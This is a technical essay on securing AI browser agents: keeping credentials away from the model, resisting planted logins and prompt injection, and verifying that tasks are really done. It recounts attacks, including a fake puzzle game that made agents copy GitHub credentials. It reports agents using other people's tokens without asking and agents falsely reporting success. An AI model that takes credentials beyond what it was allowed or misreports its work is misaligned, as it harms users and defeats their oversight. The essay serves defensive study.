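- The runtime releases the secret for *k* only to site(*k*).
- Every signed-in session in which the agent acts belongs to an account in *K*(*R*, *P*).

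A password manager can fully meet the first condition without meeting the second, because the agent can still type in a username and password that it read on a page.

### Signed in to the attacker's account

Web developers met the planted credential long before agents existed. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, described an attack they called login cross-site request forgery. Ordinary request forgery abuses a session the victim already has, whereas the login version starts a new one:

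1. The attacker opens an account at an honest site, such as a search engine.
2. The victim visits the attacker's page, which silently submits the attacker's own username and password to the honest site.
3. The password is correct, so the site sends the victim's browser a cookie for the attacker's account.
4. The victim carries on using the site, which saves her activity in the attacker's account.

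On a search engine, the attacker could then read the victim's searches in his account's history. On PayPal, a dishonest merchant could sign a customer in to his account just before she added a credit card, so the card would be saved to his account. Barth and colleagues found Yahoo, PayPal and Google vulnerable at the time.

Some sites put the session identifier in the web address, so a link alone, without a login form, could sign the victim in as the attacker. If the site keeps the same identifier after the victim logs in with her own password, the attacker who chose the identifier can also use her session. Sites can prevent this by issuing a new identifier at login.

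Many sites that had fixed ordinary request forgery left their login pages unprotected. The usual defence ties a secret value to the user's session, but no session exists before login. Barth and colleagues recommended that login pages reject requests from other sites. The server can recognise these requests from a header the browser attaches.

As with ordinary request forgery, the defence fails if an agent fills in the site's real form, in this case with the attacker's login from a pop-up. The website can't detect the attack because the username and password are valid, and only the runtime can have a record of which account Mira chose.

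### Filling the password outside the model

A model can't leak a password it never received. In a design that keeps the password away from the model, signing in works like this:

1. The model proposes to sign in, without naming a password.
2. The runtime gets the site's address from the browser, not from the page's text or the screenshot.
3. A password manager looks for a login saved for that address and fills in nothing if there is none.
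4. If the user approves, the manager puts the username and password directly into the form.
5. The model receives its next observation after the login.

Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2008) lists two security benefits of password managers, protection against phishing pages and the ability to use harder passwords without having to remember them. A phishing page can copy a bank's logo and wording, but not its address. Ordinary code compares the page's address with the one saved with the password, so persuasive text has no effect on the result.

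Tests by Guardio Labs, a security research group, show the risk of letting an agent judge a site by its appearance. According to Fox News, the researchers sent an AI browser a fake e-mail from the bank Wells Fargo. The browser opened the link to a phishing page without checking it and helped the user enter login details there. In another test, it bought an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop and filled in the payment details. Checking the site's address against the one the password belongs to would have prevented the login but not the purchase, because a card number isn't tied to one site.

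Even if the runtime fills in a password without showing it to the model, the model can still see it if the runtime sends the completed form back as page text. Two of the products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested could read hidden password fields. A runtime therefore has to remove the contents of password fields from the page text and the accessibility tree, and cover them in screenshots, since many forms have a "show password" button that the agent could click.

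### What the products do in late 2026

Google's Chrome uses this design. Parker states that the agent asks for confirmation before Chrome signs in through Google Password Manager, and that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* adds that the user can review and remove sites where she has allowed automatic sign-in. Google also lists account creation among the steps that Gemini may ask the user to take over. This matters for the second condition, because an agent that opens an account may give the user one she never wanted.

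In July 2026, the browser that ChatGPT runs on a remote computer accepted no credentials and stopped when a site required them. By November, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it paused at a login page and gave the user a secure form. The form sends the username and password directly to the remote browser, and the model doesn't see them.

Before the form appears, another model checks for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the site's address and a preview of the form. These checks are weaker than a password manager's comparison of the site's address with the saved one, because a model can misjudge a page and a user may assume the agent opened the right one.

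Since 2 December, ChatGPT's "dots", assistants that keep working between chats, have also been able to use saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the user approves the login and that, with the password manager 1Password, the model doesn't receive the password.

Some agents skip the login because they work in a browser where the user has already signed in. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that ChatGPT's Chrome extension can, with permission, act on signed-in sites such as Gmail and Salesforce.

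| Agent | How it gets into an account | Sessions it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in the user's own Chrome | Existing session, or Google Password Manager with permission | Every site where the user is signed in |
| Gemini Spark in a remote browser | The user takes over and signs in | Those in the remote browser |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | The user fills in a secure form | Those in the remote browser |
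| ChatGPT dots | A saved login, after the user approves | Those in the dot's own browser |
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | Existing session | Signed-in sites, with permission |

Most of these descriptions are the companies' own, so they show how the products should work and not how well they withstand attack.

### Signed-out sessions and user takeover

An agent that starts without any logins has no account to expose. Atlas, the browser that OpenAI shut down in August 2026, had a logged-out mode for this. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explained that in this mode the agent used no existing cookies and entered no account without the user's specific approval. An agent without a login can't reach Mira's invoice, which is behind one.

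Keeping an agent signed out also doesn't protect it against planted credentials. If anything, an agent stuck at a login page has more use for a planted username and password than one already signed in.

In a user takeover, the agent stops at the login page, the user types the password and any second-factor code, and the agent resumes in the signed-in session. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which describes a product since retired, the system took no screenshots while the user had control. The password therefore stayed out of the model's input and the saved conversation.

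Takeover is safe only if the agent has reached the right site. If it followed a stranger's link to an imitation of the portal, Mira would type her password into the imitation. The dialog that hands her control should show the browser's address beside the one saved for that supplier. A mismatch should stop the login, since people tend to overlook one changed letter.

### An open session needs no password

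None of these login methods protects the session that follows. Once a site has checked the password and the second code, it accepts a session cookie in their place. Notebookcheck points out that this cookie alone is enough to enter the account, and that ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps it on a computer the user can't see. An injected instruction can misuse the account without stealing the cookie, because the agent is already logged in with it.

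OpenAI keeps these sessions for later tasks until they expire or the user clears the site's data. The dots work the same way, according to Xcelcor. If Mira approves a login to the portal for the March invoice, her agent may still be signed in when an unrelated task in April takes it to a malicious page. A runtime could clear the session at the end of each task, but Mira would then have to approve every login and perhaps fetch a code from her phone. That is reasonable for a bank but a nuisance for a supplier she deals with daily.

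Secrets also appear on pages after login. A developer site may display a new access key once, and an account page may list recovery codes. If the agent takes a screenshot of such a page, the secret becomes part of the model's input. The retired ChatGPT agent kept screenshots in the conversation history until the user deleted them, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. OpenAI tells users not to type passwords into the chat, but that advice doesn't cover a key that a website displays.

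One-time codes in e-mail are harder to protect because the agent may need to read e-mail to do its job. OpenAI describes an agent that looks through the user's calendar and messages to plan a group dinner. A malicious comment on a website directs it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. Many websites let anyone who can read the account holder's e-mail reset the password, so an agent with access to the inbox can also get into accounts whose passwords it never had.

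A runtime can treat a one-time code as a credential even though it arrives as content. It could replace the code with a reference, as Secure-CUA does with other hidden text, and insert the code only on the site that requested it. Recognising these codes is difficult because a six-digit number may also be an order number.

Passkeys avoid this problem at login. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device or in her password manager and answers a challenge only from the site where she registered it, so there is no code to read or forward. But a passkey login also gives the browser a cookie, and e-mail remains a way into the account if the site still uses it for resets.

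### The fake game

In June 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published a test that used such an open session. The researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded deliberately wrong answers. When a user asked an AI browser to play, the agent learned that the normal rules did not apply in the game. The last step sent the agent to a page that redirected to the user's private code repository on GitHub, where the agent copied login credentials and passed them to the game.

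The test worked on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. None of the agents treated the request as a breach of its safety rules. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, summarises the vendors' responses as LayerX reported them:

| Vendor | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed the flaw in Atlas |
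| Perplexity | Closed the report without acting |
| Anthropic | Attempted a fix, which LayerX found ineffective |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | Did not respond |

LayerX had reported the flaw to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026, so the results may not reflect the versions available now. The researchers used a harmless text file as the target and gave no success rates. Still, products from six vendors failed in the same way, which is useful evidence that the weakness was not confined to one company's model.

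A password manager would not have prevented this leak, because the credentials were ordinary text in a file on a site where the user had already signed in. Masking might not have helped either, since the file was the user's own and a runtime could reasonably have labelled it as trusted. Chrome's limits on the sites agents can use fit this case better. Solving a puzzle doesn't require GitHub, so the runtime could have refused the redirect.

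LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading anything from a signed-in account and raise an alarm when a page claims the rules don't apply. Asking could have stopped this attack if the user had paid attention. The alarm depends on the page's wording, so an attacker who knows about it can invent a game with more ordinary rules.

### Tokens that do less and expire sooner

Another approach is to give the agent a credential that is worth less to a thief. Many online services can issue tokens through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The user approves the access on the service's own page, and the service issues a token with a scope *S*, the set of actions it permits, and an expiry time *t*ₑ. The server accepts a request for action *a* at time *t* only if

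*a* ∈ *S* and *t* < *t*ₑ.

Someone who steals the token can use it only within *S* and until *t*ₑ, whereas a stolen password usually gives access to the whole account until somebody changes it.

For Mira's invoice, the ideal token would let the agent read the company's March invoices for fifteen minutes. An attacker who obtained it could read those invoices, but could not change the supplier's settings or use the token the next day. The runtime should store the token and attach it to requests itself, so that the model doesn't receive it. It should also protect any refresh token, a second credential that a program uses to get new short-lived tokens, because a thief could use it to keep access after the first token expires.

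An agent can still do harm with a narrowly scoped token. If it is hijacked while holding a token for making payments, it can pay a forger during the minutes the token is valid, so the payment still needs the check on the recipient. Most tokens also work for anyone who presents them.

The larger problem for computer-use agents is that websites generally issue tokens for programming interfaces, while an agent that clicks through pages needs a session cookie. People often use these agents because a site has no such interface. The closest substitute for a token is a separate account with fewer rights. If the portal lets Mira's company create a second user who can only view invoices, it will refuse everything else, even when a page has taken control of the agent. The session may last for weeks, but an attacker could do little with it beyond viewing invoices.

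### Credentials an agent comes across

An agent may also use the wrong credential when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes two such cases. In one, the model needed to work on a GitHub repository but wasn't signed in. It searched for a credential without asking its user to sign in, and used an access token that it knew belonged to a different user.

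In the other case, the model needed information from an internal knowledge base but had no tool for querying it. On the computer, it found a Slack token meant for another program and used it to post a question to a bot in a public channel from the user's account.

In the GitHub case, the agent violated the second condition by acting under a name that nobody had chosen for the task. In the Slack case, the account was the user's own, but she had given the token to a different program for a different purpose. A runtime that records only account names would have allowed the agent to use that token, so the runtime also has to record which program may use each credential.

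Neither case involved an injection, so an injection detector would have found nothing. Two cases don't show how often this happens, but in both the agent could use the tokens only because it could access them. An operating-system sandbox can hide the folders and settings where other programs keep their keys. The agent then has to ask the user when it lacks access, even if the model would otherwise have searched for a credential.

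### The pop-up on the portal

Suppose Mira's agent opens the supplier's portal and finds a pop-up instructing customers to use a new shared login, with the username and password printed below. Whoever runs that account could see what the agent uploads and put a forged March invoice there for it to download. If the portal asks for bank details for refunds, the agent might save the company's details in the stranger's account, much as the PayPal customer saved her card.

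The runtime can stop most of this by letting only the password manager fill password fields. If the model proposes typing the printed password, the runtime blocks it, whatever reason the model gives. The password manager offers the only login it has for the portal's address, the one Mira saved.

The rule doesn't cover a link in the pop-up that signs the agent in directly, as in the older attacks with session identifiers. After any page that could have changed the session, ordinary code should therefore check that the agent is still using the account Mira saved. It should compare the customer numbers that the portal assigns, because the other account's owner may have set its display name to the name of Mira's company. This works only if the portal shows the number in a part of the page that customers can't edit and someone has told the runtime where to find it.

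OpenAI relies on the user to check which account the agent is using. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises people to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong account. Mira can do that only if she is watching, but she delegated the task so she wouldn't have to watch.

The offer could be genuine, since some suppliers give all their customers one login, and some manuals print a test account. The user can permit the use of either. If Mira had asked the agent to try the software with the demonstration account in its manual, that account would be in *K*(*R*, *P*) because of her request. For the portal, the agent can report the pop-up and continue with the saved login. If the saved login no longer works, the agent stops and tells Mira, who can ask the supplier and save the new login herself.

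## How can an agent know the task is done if the page may lie?

Suppose Mira's agent starts paying an invoice on a supplier's portal, and a banner then reads "payment received". If the banner is false, the agent may stop with the invoice still unpaid. A false error message, such as "payment failed, please try again", can make the agent pay twice. False messages can also cause harm in later steps, since an agent that uploads a company's records and deletes the local copies after seeing "upload complete" will destroy the records if the message was false.

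Shapira and colleagues' attacks on web agents include one that persuades the agent that the task is complete or that it must stop at once, and another that keeps it refreshing a page or repeating an action without end. The first needs no login or special permission. *Are We Done Yet?* (2025) describes the same two mistakes in agents that nobody is attacking. Some declare an unfinished task complete, and others finish a task, fail to notice and carry on. Checking whether a task is complete is therefore also useful on websites that aren't malicious.

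### False claims of success

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran each of 519 tasks twice on copies of seven websites. The second run included an obstacle that a competent person could get around, such as a "Saved" message when the server had stored nothing. A program then checked the website's database without using the agent's report.

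When the six text-reading agents declared a run with an obstacle finished, they had failed the task 54 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order's status. On tasks whose obstacle mainly required checking the result, the agents' pass rates fell by 25 to 39 percentage points, while people's fell by 10 points at the first attempt on a smaller sample of such tasks. The researchers chose difficult obstacles, so these rates don't apply to ordinary browsing.

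*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The agent claimed success in 45 per cent of the airline failures and 47 per cent of the retail failures, but in only 3 per cent of the telecom failures, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such checks may discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks had them, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

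A report can be false even if every step in it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a different branch from the one the code review was following, so the reviewers never received it. The word "completed" can also be ambiguous. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers withdrew the tool for the next step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose by 9 to 88 points in all nine deployments tested, but some models may have meant only that their own part was over.

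### Which evidence counts

The value of a piece of evidence depends on who could have made it false.

| Evidence | Who or what could make it false | What the runtime can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | The agent's mistakes, or anyone whose text it has read | Start the check |
| Text that others can write, such as a comment, a pop-up or an e-mail | Its author | Start the check |
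| The trusted part of a page, after reloading | The site's owner, a software fault or a wrong trust label | Accept it for tasks that are easy to undo |
| A record read by a separate route | Whoever controls that record | Accept it as proof |

Reloading matters because a page can display "Saved" before the server has answered or after it has rejected the change. But a reloaded portal still shows only what the supplier's system reports. Even if the banner is in the portal's own interface and the supplier is honest, the banner may refer to another invoice.

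A separate route is one that neither the page nor the agent can alter. For a payment, the runtime could read the bank's ledger through the bank's programming interface, using a read-only token. For an upload, it could compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes. The runtime hashes the local file, then fetches the stored copy and hashes that too. If the hashes match, the copy is complete and the agent can safely delete the original. A hash printed on the page is weaker evidence, because the author of a false "upload complete" message could also print the expected hash.

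A confirmation e-mail is often not independent evidence that the task is done. If the portal sends it, the e-mail and the banner come from the same system and count as one piece of evidence. Anyone can also send an e-mail that imitates a bank's wording. Checking the sender's domain excludes most imitations, but a genuine e-mail may only acknowledge that the company received an order, which it can still reject. A missing e-mail is weak evidence that the task failed, since a spam filter may have caught it.

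### How benchmarks settle the question

Researchers who test agents avoid most of these problems because they control the whole environment. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), WebArena checks the answer, the page location or the state of the website, depending on the task. For each task, OSWorld runs a script that inspects the resulting files and application settings.

These checks agree well with human judgements. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a language model that judged screenshots. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited OSWorld's scripts and found no failed runs among those they had accepted, but its two annotators identified 37 and 35 correct runs that the scripts had rejected. For example, one agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked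 only column C. Checks written by a model seem less reliable. Those in *SCALECUA* (2026) agreed with expert reviewers in 82.5 per cent of 160 cases.

State checks also need protection from the agent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten benchmarks and found that scripts and judge models fail when they rely on data the agent controls. The researchers were able to repair WebArena and OSWorld.

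In live use, nobody can reset the supplier's database before the task or open it afterwards. Nobody has written a script for Mira's request, and a bank transfer may take a day to appear. Other people may change the same records while the agent works. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) points out that some tasks have no single correct result. Two spreadsheets can both be right even if their rows are in a different order, and a logo can fit the request without matching a reference image.

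### A test written before the first page

The runtime can still fix the test for Mira's payment before the agent opens the portal. As with permission for an action, the result may depend on her request *R* and on records *s* that strangers cannot edit, but not on *c*, the rest of what the agent reads:

Done(*R*, *s*, *c*) = Done(*R*, *s*, *c*′) for any two contents *c* and *c*′.

Yin and colleagues' scoring is a good model for such a test because it specifies both the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice e-mails as read, the agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and one other message. For Mira, the test requires exactly one outgoing payment of 2,480 euros to the account on file, with the reference for this task, and forbids any other new payment and any change to the supplier's record.

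Her request also covers an invoice whose total doesn't match, in which case the correct result is no payment and a message to Mira. A forger who changes the total can therefore delay the payment, but can't make the test accept a payment to another account.

A model can draft the test if it receives only the request. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that when a model writes and applies the criteria in one call, it tends to fit them to what the agent did. They therefore have the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it receives the recording. The model's drafts also included requirements the user had never stated, so for payments a fixed template is safer than a new draft each time.

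The test of whether the task is done should run outside the model that read the pages, because text written by a stranger can change that model's verdict. *DecepEval* (2026) includes a cybersecurity task in which an injected instruction told the agent to report success. The agent recorded in three fields that access to the tool had failed, that independent verification was not completed and that the result was unknown, but in a fourth it gave the completion state as "completed". If ordinary code had derived the completion state from the other three fields, the injected instruction would have had no effect on it.

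### Models that judge recordings

When no program can inspect the result, developers often use a judge, a second model that reads a recording of the agent's screenshots and actions and decides whether it succeeded. Researchers measure a judge against people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of recordings on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

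Lù and colleagues built a difficult test for judges from recordings of people. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded a solution to each. Swapping the recordings within a pair gives competent work on the wrong task. In one recording, the logo has a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle, but every later step is correct. Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. They compared it with human labels on two sets of recordings.

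| Judge | Recordings | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Lù and colleagues | 528 difficult ones | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Lù and colleagues | The same 528 | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues | 140 and 106 | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, Rosset and colleagues | The same 140 and 106 | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |

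The Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second, where human annotators agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57. Other studies report better figures. The judge in *CUA-Universe* (2026) agreed with people in 97 per cent of cases. Of 480 runs it accepted, 475 were complete successes and none was a complete failure. Lù and colleagues selected recordings that three other models had often misjudged. A judge's published accuracy therefore depends heavily on which recordings are chosen.

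Judges also do worse when the evidence is hard to find. *OSReward* (2026) reports that accuracy on OSWorld fell from 76 to 57 per cent on runs of more than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots weren't enough to confirm that the task was complete. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), judges wrongly accepted runs when another window covered the true state. Extracting the relevant evidence first can help. *EVIDENT* (2026) found 89 to 97 per cent agreement with people when a separate step extracted the evidence, and 58 to 72 per cent when the judge received the raw screenshots.

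These errors matter more when the runtime acts on the verdict. GPT-5.5 rejected over a quarter of the successful recordings, so if it judged Mira's payments and the runtime repeated every rejected task, the agent would pay some invoices twice. When the judge reports a failure, the runtime can ask Mira about it, but should never resend a payment on that basis.

### Misleading the judge

A judge often receives the agent's written reasoning along with the screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether that reasoning alone could change the verdict. The researchers rewrote the reasoning in 800 recordings of web tasks, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one recording, the agent had selected 31 March for check-in when the user wanted 30 March. After the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the system had confirmed the correct date, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict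 from failure to success.

The most effective rewrites of the agent's reasoning claimed progress the agent had not made. They raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and another model accepted by 20 to 30 percentage points. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers wrote the false reasoning. But an agent that believes a false banner will produce similar reasoning, so the banner can influence the judge through the agent's reasoning as well as through the screenshot.

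Removing the agent's words doesn't solve the problem. Advani tested five judges on recordings without the final message, and again without any text the agent had written. The judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a random false claim more suspicious than a random true success. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any condition, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not met in training. It could flag runs for a person to review, but it recognises typical wording and doesn't check whether the refund exists.

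The bank's ledger has a similar but smaller weakness. Anyone who sends Mira's company one cent can write "invoice 4471 paid" in the description, and that text appears on the statement. The completion test should therefore be ordinary code that reads the payment's direction, amount, account number and reference as separate fields.

### Paying once

An outgoing bank entry of 2,480 euros to the account ending in 0417, with the right reference, proves that the payment for Mira's invoice went out. If there is no such entry, the payment may still be on its way. The "payment received" banner doesn't prove anything about the invoice.

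Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, explains why checking the record is not enough to prevent a second payment. Suppose the bank's website stops responding after the agent presses "Confirm". The bank may never have received the request, or the request may be in a queue and go through in ten minutes. Until the payment goes through, the account looks the same in both cases. An agent that checks, finds no payment and sends it again does the right thing in the first case but pays twice in the second. Waiting before checking helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay.

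Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including billing and e-mail, and counted the effects in a ledger. When an action had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5 per cent of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56 per cent of cases. Agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of all runs with a duplicate.

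The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique string that the client attaches to a request. If a service accepts such keys, a second request with the same key has no further effect. When Li added keys to every service, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

The runtime should therefore choose the reference for Mira's payment and never let the model change it:

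1. Before the agent opens the portal, the runtime creates a reference from Mira's request, such as "4471-MARCH", and stores it in its own log.
2. It puts the reference into the payment and, if the bank accepts idempotency keys, sends it as the key too.
3. If the response is unclear, it searches the ledger for the reference. A matching entry completes the task.
4. If there is no entry, it may repeat the request only with the same key. If the bank doesn't accept keys, it doesn't repeat the payment and asks Mira.
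5. It refuses any other payment with this reference, including one that the agent proposes in a later session.

Most banking websites don't offer such keys to someone filling in a form, and a bank may accept two transfers with the same reference text. The reference then helps the company find a duplicate, but only the runtime prevents one, by refusing a payment whose reference is already in its log. A page can't get around this check by telling the agent to "resubmit under reference 4471-B", because the runtime doesn't take references from pages. If a purchase order has several invoices, each needs its own reference, or the runtime would block legitimate payments.

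### When there is no independent record

For many tasks, the only evidence is the website itself. If Mira's agent files a complaint through the supplier's contact form, a thank-you page may be all she gets. The agent should report what it did and what the page displayed, and describe the result as "submitted, not confirmed". It should also tell her what would confirm it, such as a reply from a named person at the supplier. In Li's tests, agents could list in their final report the operations they were unsure about, or ask a simulated operator who knew the true state.

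Asking the operator can work better than relying on an incomplete check. In runs where an action had taken effect despite an error, and the service gave no way to read back the result, the strongest models asked the operator 87 per cent of the time, and 13 per cent of the runs ended in a duplicate. When the models could read back the result, they mostly trusted what they found, and about 30 per cent of the runs ended in a duplicate. The operator in these tests always had the answer, but a busy finance department may not.

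If the bank's ledger has no entry yet, the runtime should send Mira a message built from its log: "2,480 euros sent to the account ending in 0417, reference 4471-MARCH. The bank's record does not show the payment yet. It will not be sent again without your approval." The runtime can search the ledger again the next morning without involving the model, and mark the invoice as paid only when the entry appears.
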